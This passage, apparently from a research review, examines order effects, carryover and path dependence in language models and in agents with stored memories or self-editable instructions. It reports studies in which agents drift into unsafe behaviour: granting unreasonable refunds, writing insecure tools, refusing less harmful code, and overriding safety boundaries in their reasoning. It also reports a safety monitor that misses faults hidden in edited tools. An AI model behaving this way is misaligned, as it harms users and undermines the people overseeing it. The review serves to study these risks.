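The earlier answer seems to affect the model only when the model takes it to be its own. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, the answering model changed it about as often as when it was hidden (33.2% of the time versus 31.3%).

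Kumaran and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for this bias. The first was that the model copied its earlier answer without reading the question again. To check this, they asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these false answers but only 8.8% of its real ones, so it was still processing the question. The second was that text in the context outweighed knowledge stored in the weights. But when the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, the model still changed fewer of its answers when they were visible (17.2%) than when they were hidden (33.2%).

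These results are strong evidence that models can treat their past answers as commitments, but the experiments differ in two ways from the case of an agent that settles its values one at a time. First, the questions were about facts, and a model might be more or less likely to stick to a moral verdict. Second, the model reconsidered the same question each time, whereas sequential settling requires a verdict on one conflict to influence a different one, as when the pharmacist case changes the advice to the teacher.

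*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) suggests a mechanism for this kind of inertia. According to Temkit's description of the analysis, a conversation's history constrains the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), which traps the model in consistent patterns of behaviour. This mechanism could apply to values as well as facts, though the inertia would again be limited to a single conversation.

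### Do verdicts spread to new cases?

Temkit's experiment comes closer to sequential settling because each test item differed from the items before it. The models judged whether code was ready for release, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each test item came either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers already filled in. These answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The experiment tested 12 models and repeated every condition ten times, for about 84,000 calls in total.

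Temkit concludes that models drift towards the answers that dominate their history, with an average shift of about five percentage points towards "no". Temkit also concludes that negative histories pull models more strongly than positive ones, and that even a balanced history makes models more negative. The scores printed in the paper seem to support a different conclusion.

Temkit defines the bias score as the probability of a target answer after the history minus its probability in a fresh context, so a positive score should mean that the target answer became more likely. The target is "yes" after a history of mostly "yes" answers and "no" after the other two kinds of history.

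| Earlier answers | Bias score | What the score means by Temkit's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | "No" became 11.3 points less likely |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | "No" became 10.1 points less likely |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" became 5.3 points more likely |

The five-point figure comes from the average of the three scores, which is −0.054. By the definition of the score, every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and a history of mostly "no" answers had the largest effect. This result is nearly the opposite of the paper's headline claim.

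Other evidence in the paper supports the definition. Five of its examples are rude or inflammatory comments, such as one calling an idea the dumbest the writer had ever heard. In a fresh context, the small model GPT-4.1 Nano judged each of them inappropriate ten times out of ten. After ten mostly negative verdicts, it judged each of them appropriate every time, and these items received a score of −1. In the code reviews, Temkit also measured the probability that an answer would begin with "yes". It started at 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and it rose after every kind of history, including the negative ones.

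If the definition is right, the main effect did not come from models repeating their earlier verdicts. It may have come from contrast, with a mediocre pull request looking acceptable after a series of terrible ones. The histories may also have taught the models how strict to be. The filled-in answers were all accurate, and the models were extremely strict about code to begin with, even though a third of the test items were meant to be clearly good. A model that learns a standard from accurate examples is responding to evidence rather than sticking to its earlier answers.

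The size of the effect is also uncertain. Temkit reports a standardised effect (the mean shift divided by the standard deviation) of −0.17. But about 7% of the answers could not be classified as "yes" or "no", and these were more common in fresh contexts. Depending on how they are counted, the effect could be anywhere from −0.025 to −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, and the effect is negative across the whole range, but it could be considerably weaker than the reported figure.

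Temkit's finding that five earlier turns had the same effect as 50 would bear directly on how a history of verdicts accumulates. Average scores were flat from 5 turns to 50, but the experiment did not test fewer than five. In a follow-up, the probability of "yes" from Llama 3.2 3B kept rising between 5 and 50 turns.

Temkit also tested whether the position of biased turns matters, but the test can't show this because the biased turns seem to have added nothing. Five mostly negative turns were placed at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout it, and the other 45 turns were balanced answers. The scores were similar, at −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. With 50 balanced turns and no biased ones, the same two models scored −0.30 and −0.45 on code reviews, an average of about −0.38.

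When Temkit replaced the 50 judgments in the balanced history with trivia questions, such as what the capital of France is, the shift shrank from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect therefore came from having earlier judgments in the context, whatever their balance.

Shifts in either direction were larger where a model had been unsure. The effect was −0.36 on items where the model's answers varied most in a fresh context, compared with −0.15 on items where it always gave the same answer. This is consistent with conversation history mattering most for unsettled judgments, and it means that a study of clear-cut cases would tend to underestimate the influence of history on difficult ones. The result was least certain for content moderation, the domain closest to a value judgment, where the confidence interval that allows for the choice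 of test items ran from −0.23 to +0.01.

Temkit wrote the conversation histories for the main experiment. In a smaller one, three models judged 21 items in a single conversation, so their own answers formed the history. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the probability of "no" rose from 0.07 to 1. But the later items deserved more rejections, as Temkit acknowledges, so this rise is not evidence of carryover. When good and bad items were interleaved, the models' answers differed from those in a fresh context but did not drift as the conversation went on.

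The other evidence on carryover is mixed. Carryover appeared in the chess questions of *Written Once, Read Differently*, but Hosseini and colleagues found the same overall pattern of answers whether the questions were asked in one conversation or in separate ones. None of these experiments gives a model several moral dilemmas in different orders, lets it reach its own verdicts, and compares the changes with a measured noise floor. An experiment that did so would be the closest laboratory version of the pharmacist and the teacher.

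### When a change of mind is not an order effect

Measuring an order effect requires giving a model the same material in different orders. Comparing its answers before and after a long debate doesn't measure one, because the debate may have given the model good reasons to change its view.

In some of Tennant and colleagues' conversations, the user added a new fact that challenged the model's advice. In one, a hotel guest who wanted to expose the management's misconduct learned that armed guards searched every departing visitor and that there was no way to send a message out. New facts like this moved the final judgment by as much as 0.66 points on the scale from −1 to 1, while a remark about the weather had a negligible effect. A sensible adviser should respond to relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones, so the 0.66 shift is not evidence that the models had no settled values.

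Pressure from the user is harder to classify. When the user stated an opinion at the start, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards it by 2–6.5% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. An opinion from someone who knows the situation might be weak evidence about what to do, but Tennant and colleagues treat it as irrelevant to which arguments are best. Either way, the shift came from adding an opinion, which can be done without reordering the arguments.

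Genuine reasons can still produce an order effect if a model weighs them unevenly. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. When the model could not see its first answer, advice that contradicted the answer changed its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it would have changed the ideal reasoner's, while advice that agreed changed it by about 1.1 times as much.

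Suppose an undecided model receives two equally strong arguments, one that multiplies the odds in favour of acting by 4 and one that multiplies them by ¼. An ideal reasoner would end up undecided in either order, because the factors cancel. But suppose the model doubles the weight of any argument that contradicts its current view, so that a factor of ¼ becomes 1/16. If the argument for acting comes first, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and then fall to 1 to 4, so the model ends up against acting. If the argument against acting comes first, the model ends up in favour. The later argument has more influence both times, as it did on average when Tennant and colleagues sent the arguments in separate messages.

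A model that sticks to an earlier answer it can see would instead favour the earlier argument. Which tendency is stronger could depend on how firmly the model committed itself in its first reply. In Tennant and colleagues' conversations, that reply often listed factors on both sides, so the model had little to stick to. Kumaran and colleagues required a single-letter answer, and the model never changed it when given no advice against it.

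## What happens to an order effect when the conversation ends, and what could make it last?

An order effect disappears in a fresh context because the conversation that produced it never changed the weights. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the weights and the text so far determine a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one, either by taking the most probable or by a random draw. In symbols,

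P(next token) = f(W, C),

where W stands for the weights and C for the context. If C contains the pharmacist's case, the model's verdict on it and then the teacher's case, the formula gives one set of probabilities. If C contains only the teacher's case, it gives another, and carryover is the difference between the two. When someone asks about the teacher in a fresh context, the model returns to the second set exactly, since W is the same and the pharmacist is no longer in C.

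A reset restores the model's original probabilities, but its answers can still vary from one conversation to the next. Suppose that in a fresh context the model advises the teacher to report the copying 70% of the time. About three in ten fresh conversations will then end with advice to keep quiet, even though none of them mentions a pharmacist.

The formula also assumes that W is fixed and that C includes everything the model reads. Temkit warns that companies may update a model without changing its name, and a chat application may add saved notes to the context without showing them to the user. An order effect that seems to survive a reset could come from either.

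### A secret choice that nobody had made

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used a guessing game to show how completely a model's commitments depend on text. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A program wrote that reply for the models, so every run had the same transcript and the same internal state, and no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When the program later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

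The result changed once the text included a choice. When a sentence stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. In another version, random sampling picked an option and the program added it to the conversation. The models' later answers matched that pick about 99% of the time.

Shkolnikov also asked the models to explain their choices, and the explanations fitted whichever option had been sampled. If the text already contained a reason for the choice, the models gave that reason. A model can therefore give a sensible justification for a choice made at random.

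The experiment covered two mid-sized models, so the 99% figure may not hold elsewhere. The claim that no secret choice existed doesn't depend on which models were tested, because identical text and weights give identical probabilities. The later question also asked the models to recall a choice, so following the record was the correct answer. Kumaran and colleagues' latitude questions are a better test of whether a model will reconsider, because the model was free to change its answer.

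This suggests that, in value conflicts, a model keeps its dispositions between conversations but not its commitments. The weights had no strong preference among the ten options in the game, but they may strongly favour one verdict on the pharmacist, and that preference would survive every reset. If they favour the verdicts almost equally, though, the first verdict may be little better than a random pick, and writing it down turns it into a commitment with a plausible reason attached.

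### How much does a reset remove?

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) asked versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini open questions about their past and their relationships, addressing them as therapy clients or as interview subjects. They compared 100 sessions in which every answer stayed in the context with another 100 in which each question came in a fresh context. They counted how often 11 themes appeared in the answers, including punishment, shame and fear of being replaced.

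The first answer averaged 2.33 themes in both kinds of session. This match is mainly a check on the experiment, because the first question has no history. After that, the number of themes rose by 0.044 per question in the continuous sessions and fell by 0.037 per question in the sessions with resets. The fall suggests that the later questions drew out fewer themes on their own, so the effect of history is the difference between the two trends, about 0.08 themes per question.

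The resets kept 96.4% of the themes over a whole session, but 75.2% at question 11, the first open question after a change of topic. ChatGPT and Grok produced noticeably more themes at that point when they could see the earlier conversation, while Gemini produced many either way.

Most of what the models said about themselves therefore came from their weights and how the questions were framed. The conversation history had a smaller effect, which grew as the conversation went on. The study measured self-descriptions and didn't vary the order of the questions, so it can't show how much the history would affect moral verdicts. It does show that resets are useful for research, because a lasting disposition and an effect of the conversation can look the same within one conversation, but only the disposition reappears in a fresh context.

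A second experiment tested whether a message could undo the effect while the old conversation remained visible. After the fifth question, some models were told not to treat their earlier self-descriptions as factual memories, and the number of themes per answer fell by 0.67. Other models were flatly contradicted about what they had said, and the number showed no detectable fall. Khadangi and colleagues suggest that the contradiction may have revived the themes by naming them. The evidence is limited because Gemini accounted for much of the fall after the instruction, and the totals for the whole session were not clearly below normal. If stored text works similarly, though, a correction added to an old note could leave much of the note's influence in place.

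### How an effect could outlast the conversation

An order effect can last only if it enters persistent state, meaning anything that outlasts a conversation and shapes later ones. Notes are the simplest example. Suppose an agent saves its advice to the pharmacist in a file. Weeks later a teacher asks for help, and the software searches the file for similar cases and copies the pharmacist's entry into the new context. The model then reads its old advice just as it would have in one long conversation.

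*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a feedback loop in such a system. A stored record influences how the agent handles the current task, and the agent then stores the result, which can influence later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the original record doesn't remove the records it helped produce. If someone deletes the pharmacist's entry, the file may still contain advice the agent gave a dozen teachers under its influence.

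Notes also change as agents summarise them to save space. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary records that the user likes spicy food, a later one that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent eventually suggests wings made with one of the hottest chillies in the world.

Summaries could distort verdicts in the same way. The first note might read that the agent narrowly favoured silence because these patients could not pay, and a shorter version might read that the agent favours need over rules. The shorter version omits how close the decision was and the conditions that limited it to one kind of case, so the verdict becomes a principle that applies to teachers, accountants and everyone else.

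Lam and colleagues propose regularly checking the agent's notes against an unedited log of what happened. If each round of summarising adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rounds could reach Tε. Correcting the notes against the log every N rounds limits the error to about Nε. With 1,000 rounds and a check every 20, the limit falls from 1,000ε to about 20ε. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that each check repairs the notes almost completely.

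The log would keep the agent's record accurate but do little about path dependence. If the agent favoured the pharmacist's silence only because of the order in which it considered its cases, the log would preserve that verdict. The log would help only if the agent or its developers used it to reconsider the verdict.

Another safeguard that Lam and colleagues propose could even make order matter more. The software would reject any new entry that contradicts a protected set of core facts, to guard the memory against errors and malicious text. Applied to values, this is close to the rule that List calls priority to the past, because an early verdict that enters the core set would block every later verdict that conflicts with it. Lam and colleagues recognise the general danger, and give the example of an agent that fails to accept that a user has moved house.

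Forgetting would weaken old entries unevenly. Lam and colleagues describe a formula in which an entry's relevance is exp(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the agent last retrieved it and η and κ control how fast relevance falls. With κ = 1 and η = 10 days, relevance falls to 37% after 10 days and to 5% after 30. Each retrieval resets t to zero, so a verdict on a common kind of dilemma might never fade, while a verdict on a rare one would soon disappear.

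Some agents can also edit the instructions that their software loads at the start of every conversation, and these could have a wider influence than notes. An entry about the pharmacist affects only the conversations in which the search finds it, whereas an instruction to put need above rules is in the context for every question. It is also a command, so the model may be less inclined to treat it as one past opinion among several. Lam and colleagues use "goal drift" to mean an agent's gradual departure from its original instructions as biases accumulate in its memory. If the agent can edit its instructions, those biases could enter the instructions too.

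Training on the model's own outputs is the only one of these channels that changes the weights, so a fresh context would not remove its effects. If developers trained a new version on conversations in which the old version had favoured silence, the new version might favour silence even without notes. It is unclear whether repeated training would preserve such accidents. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) reviews a result about chains of ideal Bayesian learners, each taught only by examples from the one before. The starting examples eventually stop having an effect, and the chain comes to reflect the assumptions that all the learners share. Real training differs because each version inherits the weights of the last, so the assumptions themselves can change. A model trained repeatedly on its own output may also gradually lose information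 about the original data, which researchers call model collapse. Developers usually filter the outputs they train on, which could remove an accidental preference or, if the filter favours it, strengthen it.

### The strongest case for the analogy

Unlike the chatbot in the pharmacist example, an agent with stored notes has values that can change from one conversation to the next. Its behaviour depends on both its fixed weights and its notes, and it can settle a conflict by adding a note. If settling the pharmacist's case before the teacher's would leave it with different notes than the reverse order, the process is path-dependent.

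If an agent's only persistent state is reloaded text, its goals would persist through the same mechanism that produces the carryover seen in experiments. The model's probabilities depend on the text in its context, however that text got there. An earlier verdict has the same influence whether it was written a minute ago in the same conversation or a month ago and copied in from a file, as long as the text is the same. The agent wouldn't need any new ability to reflect on its goals for them to persist this way.

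The main weakness is that the saved text usually won't match the original conversation. A file contains extracts and summaries, and the software chooses which of them the model reads. Even small differences can matter. Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible earlier answer stopped influencing the model when they attributed it to another model. A note reading "the assistant recommended silence" might therefore influence the model less than the original reply would, if the model doesn't recognise the assistant as itself.

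An agent could also store thousands of contradictory verdicts without ever consolidating them into a single set of goals. Reloading its notes could make accidental early verdicts last, but the agent would still need some reason to reconcile them. Developers can search the notes for odd principles, compare two copies of an agent, or delete the notes and start again, all of which are harder when a preference is stored in the weights.

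### How strong would the feedback have to be?

Whether an early verdict has a permanent effect depends on how strongly stored verdicts influence new ones, not just on whether the agent stores it. The following simple model illustrates this and doesn't come from the literature.

Suppose an agent faces a long series of similar dilemmas and stores each verdict as "yes" or "no". Let x be the share of stored verdicts that are "yes". The chance that the next verdict is "yes" is

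p = 0.5 + k(x − 0.5).

The feedback slope k measures how much a change in the share of stored "yes" verdicts changes the chance that the next verdict is "yes". If k is 0, the agent ignores its record. If k is 0.2 and 90% of the stored verdicts are "yes", the chance of another "yes" is 58%.

When the agent has stored n verdicts and adds one more, the expected share of "yes" becomes (nx + p)/(n + 1). Substituting for p and subtracting 0.5 gives the expected distance from an even split:

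expected new distance = (n + k)/(n + 1) × (x − 0.5).

If k is below 1, the fraction is below 1, so the distance is expected to shrink with every verdict. If k is exactly 1, the expected distance never changes.

The table compares two agents that each start with one "yes" and one "no" in the store. One agent's first verdict is "yes" and the other's is "no". Each entry is the expected difference between their shares of "yes" verdicts, in percentage points.

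| Feedback slope k | After the first verdict | With 100 stored | With 10,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 33.3 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

With a slope of 0.2, the effect of a chance first verdict almost vanishes after 100 verdicts. With a slope of 0.9, it also fades eventually, but so slowly that it would still be clear in an agent that had settled only a few thousand conflicts.

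If the weights favour one answer from the start, the model's baseline rate would replace 0.5 in the formula. For example, if the model says "yes" 80% of the time without notes and k is below 1, the share of "yes" verdicts drifts towards 80% whatever the first few verdicts were. The chains of Bayesian learners similarly return to their shared assumptions.

The case k = 1 is known as a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one white and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour. From this start, the share of white balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Early draws matter most because each added ball makes up a larger part of the urn when there are fewer balls in it. An agent that chose each verdict by copying a random entry from its store would behave the same way.

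Limiting the size of the store would not prevent this. If the agent kept only 50 verdicts and each new one replaced an old one at random, then with k = 1 the share of "yes" would wander until all 50 verdicts were the same, after which it could never change. Forgetting would remove the early verdicts but make the final outcome more extreme.

The agent's chance of saying "yes" might also not rise in a straight line with the share of "yes" verdicts in its record. Suppose the agent reads three stored verdicts at random and follows the majority. If 60% of the store is "yes", the chance of a "yes" majority is 3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³, or about 65%. If 40% is "yes", the chance is about 35%. The curve is S-shaped, with a slope of 1.5 in the middle, so small leads grow. If the agent also ignored its record and decided at random one time in ten, its share of "yes" would end up near 94% or near 6%, depending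 largely on the early verdicts. If it ignored the record more than a third of the time, the slope in the middle would fall below 1, and the share would end up near 50% whatever the early verdicts were.

Temkit's filled-in histories give a rough idea of k for judgments on different items. The mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories differed by 80 points in their share of "yes" answers. There are two estimates of k because the paper's text and its formula differ on the direction of the shifts. If the text is right, "yes" was 16.6 points more likely after the mostly "yes" history than after the mostly "no" one, and k is about 0.21. If the formula is right, "yes" was 6 points less likely, and k is about −0.08. A negative k would push the agent back towards the middle.

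A cruder calculation divides the headline shift of about five points by the 40 points between a 90% history and a balanced one, which gives 0.13. This is less reliable because the five-point average also includes the balanced histories. The results don't suggest a steep S-shaped response either. Even if the text is right, the steepest slope, between balanced and mostly "yes" histories, is only about 0.39.

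All of these values are far below 1, so the influence of an agent's early verdicts would mostly fade with this kind of feedback. But the slope could be much steeper for a dilemma on which a model is almost evenly divided, since the histories had the most effect on items like that. Moral verdicts might also generalise more readily from one case to the next than judgments about code or meals, because people often defend them by appealing to principles.

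The slope is much higher when the same case returns. In Shkolnikov's game, the model repeated a choice shown in its context about 99% of the time. For a yes/no question, that would mean a 99% chance of "yes" after a stored "yes" and 1% after a stored "no", so the slope k would be about 0.98. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the model never changed a visible answer when it received no advice, which corresponds to a slope of 1.

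Whether early accidents last may therefore depend on how the agent decides that two cases are alike. If it treats the teacher as a new problem, k may be close to 0.2 or even lower. If it treats the teacher as another instance of the pharmacist's problem and reuses the verdict, k may be close to 1. Judges face the same question with precedents, and they can limit an old ruling by pointing to facts that made it special. If an agent's summaries have dropped those facts, it would find it harder to tell the cases apart, so losing detail could raise the feedback slope as well as distort the notes.

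### Passing influences that last in people

People have no reset, but psychologists have looked for cases in which a passing influence has a lasting effect on what someone values. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described what they called coherent arbitrariness. They asked students whether they would buy various products, including wine and computer accessories, for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with above-average numbers offered 57–107% more than the others, although the number had nothing to do with the products. Almost all the students still priced the products in a sensible order, such as by offering more for the better of two wines.

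The arbitrary number shifted all the prices but left their order intact. An agent could similarly look consistent even if an accident had determined where its values settled, and checking whether its verdicts fit together would not reveal the accident. In 2012, however, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary goods and found very weak effects, which makes the original finding less secure.

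Researchers have long studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the classic experiment, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down, as if the choice had changed their preferences.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern can appear when preferences don't change at all. Suppose someone's true preferences for two paintings are 7 and 6, but because ratings are noisy she rates both 6.5. When she chooses, she will probably pick the one she prefers. If her second ratings are more accurate, the chosen painting rises to 7 and the rejected one falls to 6. The experiment would then seem to show that choosing changed her preferences, when it only revealed them.

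To get round this problem, Tali Sharot and colleagues later asked people to choose between holiday destinations that were hidden from them, so the choice could not reveal an existing preference. Ratings of the "chosen" destinations still rose. In a follow-up with ordinary choices, the change was still present two and a half to three years later, and it occurred only when people had made the choice themselves. Gemma 3 12B likewise stuck only to answers that appeared to be its own. These results are reasonable evidence that making a choice can have a small lasting effect on preferences, though holiday destinations are very different from moral principles.

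In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how wrong various acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. For four of the acts, each person then talked with a chatbot instructed to change their rating. For four others, the chatbot talked about something else. Forty-seven of the participants rated the acts again 14–16 days later.

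| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Ratings of the scenarios that people had not discussed in moral terms did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one of them was trying to persuade them.

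The problem that Chen and Risen identified could affect this result too. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Some extreme ratings are partly due to chance and tend to move back towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, so part of the change might have happened without the conversation. The control scenarios are only a partial check, because their average rating started close to the middle and had less room to move towards it. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

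Even if the whole change is real, it came from persuasion rather than order, because the chatbot gave people new reasons. Participants' views about how severely to punish the same acts also shifted only slightly just after the conversations, and the overall effect on those views had disappeared two weeks later.

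## What have agents with memory or editable instructions shown so far?

An agent that keeps notes can drift, meaning that its behaviour changes as its history builds up. Suppose an agent becomes more lenient after a month of advising people who broke rules for good reasons. If it would have become equally lenient after meeting the same people in any other order, it has drifted without path dependence. A drift test compares an agent that has a history with one that has none, while an order test compares two agents that have met the same cases in different orders.

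Five recent studies let language models accumulate memories or work under standing instructions that someone, sometimes the model itself, can edit. These setups are closer to the future agent in question than the conversation experiments are, but none of the studies tests for order effects. In some, the agent's history had a lasting effect on its behaviour. In others, separate runs moved towards similar outcomes, apparently because of dispositions the models already had from training.

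### Undoing an edit

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring an agent's old instructions reverses a change in the agent once it has built up memories. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and read a short description of itself before each task. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then dealt with a series of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and decided for itself what to store. Tallam then restored the original description and left the memories in place.

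Four versions of the agent then handled five ambiguous work problems, such as a suspicious payment and an urgent software fix. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers.

| Version of the agent | Decisive style | Readiness to act | Acknowledges uncertainty | Fits its current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
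| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit and the memories together raised the score for decisive style by 5 points. After Tallam restored the description, the agent read its call for caution but still kept 3.4 of those points, or 68%. It also kept 65% of the change in readiness to act and 94% of the loss of uncertainty.

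The experiment used one small model, five tasks and a model as judge, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The agent's memories also recorded that users liked quick answers, which would have given it a reason to answer quickly even if Tallam had never edited its description. No version of the agent met the same users under the original description, so the experiment can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from a sensible response to the users. Tallam also didn't let the agent form new memories after restoring the original description. In the feedback model, an early influence either fades or persists as those new memories form.

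Tallam's second experiment tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks. It measured changes without a judge, by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the distance from an unmodified agent's answer. After Tallam restored the description, the answers were on average still about 80% as far from the unmodified agent's answers as they had been before the restoration.

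The edit can't have caused this second result, because the restored agent read the same text it would have read without the edit. Its description was back to the original, and its memory was a set of 50 short questions and answers about software, which Tallam wrote in advance and used in every run. The experiment therefore measured how much 50 unrelated items change a model's answers. GPT-4o mini's answers shrank from an average of 1,580 characters to 575, probably because the model imitated the short answers in the memory. Tallam acknowledges that this experiment can't distinguish the effect of memory from that of any other change in the context.

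Tallam plans a follow-up with 2,700 answers, which adds a version that restores the description and also clears the memory. Clearing the memory amounts to a fresh context, so this version has to match the original agent apart from random variation. The follow-up also adds filler text of the same length as the memories, which should reveal more because it would show whether the content of the memories matters or only their length.

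### Lessons that outlast the task

In *Layered Mutability*, the users' preferences happened to agree with the edit. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent learns the wrong lesson from its own successes. They wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history recorded past actions and the feedback they earned, and was followed by a new request. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

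Shao and colleagues wrote histories for the agents in which a harmful shortcut had a record of success. Across seven leading models, agents given these histories acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. None of the models did so without the histories. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the stored text made the difference. But because the researchers made the histories deliberately misleading, this drift test doesn't measure how often an agent would collect such a history by itself.

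Another of their experiments partly answers that question. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked for three rounds on ordinary problems from a standard test of software repair and summarised the strategies that had helped. The problems were meant to make the agent better at its job. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this work, and 54.4% with its own summaries in the context.

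Both effects shrank when Shao and colleagues told the agents that their memories were for reference only and that they had to decide independently. The coding agent's refusals rose to 66.9%, and the unsafe actions in the 40 cases fell, but only to 51.4%. The influence of a stored verdict therefore seems to depend partly on how much authority the agent gives it. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible answer held a model back only when the model took the answer for its own.

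The most suggestive result for path dependence came from a simulated customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds, testing it with ten requests every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. They found in the logs that the agent had granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with high ratings.

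If a single event had such a large effect, stored verdicts could influence an agent far more strongly than the conversation experiments suggest. But the agent had a reward as well as a record, so it was learning from feedback and not only repeating itself. The measure is also coarse, because each test used only ten requests.

Even if one refund caused the collapse, the order of events may not have mattered in the long run. If the same customer had arrived in round 5, the agent might have collapsed 50 rounds earlier and ended up with the same rule. The outcome would be path-dependent only if the rule never took hold under some other order. For example, an agent that had first refused several refunds, and earned good ratings for explaining why, might have treated the unreasonable request as an exception. Shao and colleagues didn't test other orders.

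Their experiment on reusable tools comes closest to sequential settling. They gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive and could write a tool to do it. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain files designed to overwrite parts of the system. Averaged over eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases, and in just over half of these the tool from the first task was insecure. An agent that had met the dangerous archive first might have written a more careful tool and used it for both. The harmless task came first in every pair, so the size of any such difference is unknown.

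These experiments changed models' weights as well as their memory. When models trained on tasks they had generated, their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting rate. Changes to the weights may therefore be slower than changes to memory but harder to reverse.

### When a local lesson becomes a general rule

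*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of the same problem. It simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant works through five ordinary tasks, and feedback on them prompts it to edit either its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its reusable tools. The researchers then switch off the editing and give it five more tasks. Each has a safe solution, but a habit from the earlier tasks could cause harm. For instance, combining every available record is useful when the assistant prepares for a medical appointment, but not when it replies to an employer.

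With three recent models, agents that had edited themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matching agents that couldn't edit themselves failed none. That zero largely reflects how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept only tests that the non-editing agent passed, then used a search program to rewrite each one, looking for a version that the self-edited agent failed and the other agent passed.

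The counts for every version the search tried are more informative. The self-edited agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the others failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the self-edited agent failed, and in 242 only the other one did. Even this gap may overstate the difference, because the search was steering towards tests that would separate the two agents. The evidence seems to give good support for a modest increase in failures, but not for an increase from 0% to 44%.

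The edits can extend a lesson beyond the case it came from. In the standing instructions, rules for "always" or "all future" tasks often took priority over the safety rules at the top of the same file. Edits to memory procedures often dropped details about when or where something applied. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, although the safe default would have been to remove them every time.

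These rules are also hard to trace to a cause. Das and colleagues attribute the failures to the whole period of self-editing, and they point out that tying a failure to a particular edit would require comparing the agent with one that differed only in that edit. They also observe that the same task can lead to one edit in one run, a different edit in another and none in a third. Two copies of an agent can therefore collect different rules from the same experiences in the same order, and this variation is the agents' equivalent of the noise floor.

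The reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, also changed after it had edited itself. The share of its reasoning records in which it overrode a safety boundary rose from 20.8% to 39.2%. Das and colleagues built a monitor to catch such reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped only 55% of the harmful answers from agents that had edited their tools, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in the tool. An agent that reviewed only its own reasoning would miss the same faults.

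### Models that rewrite their own instructions

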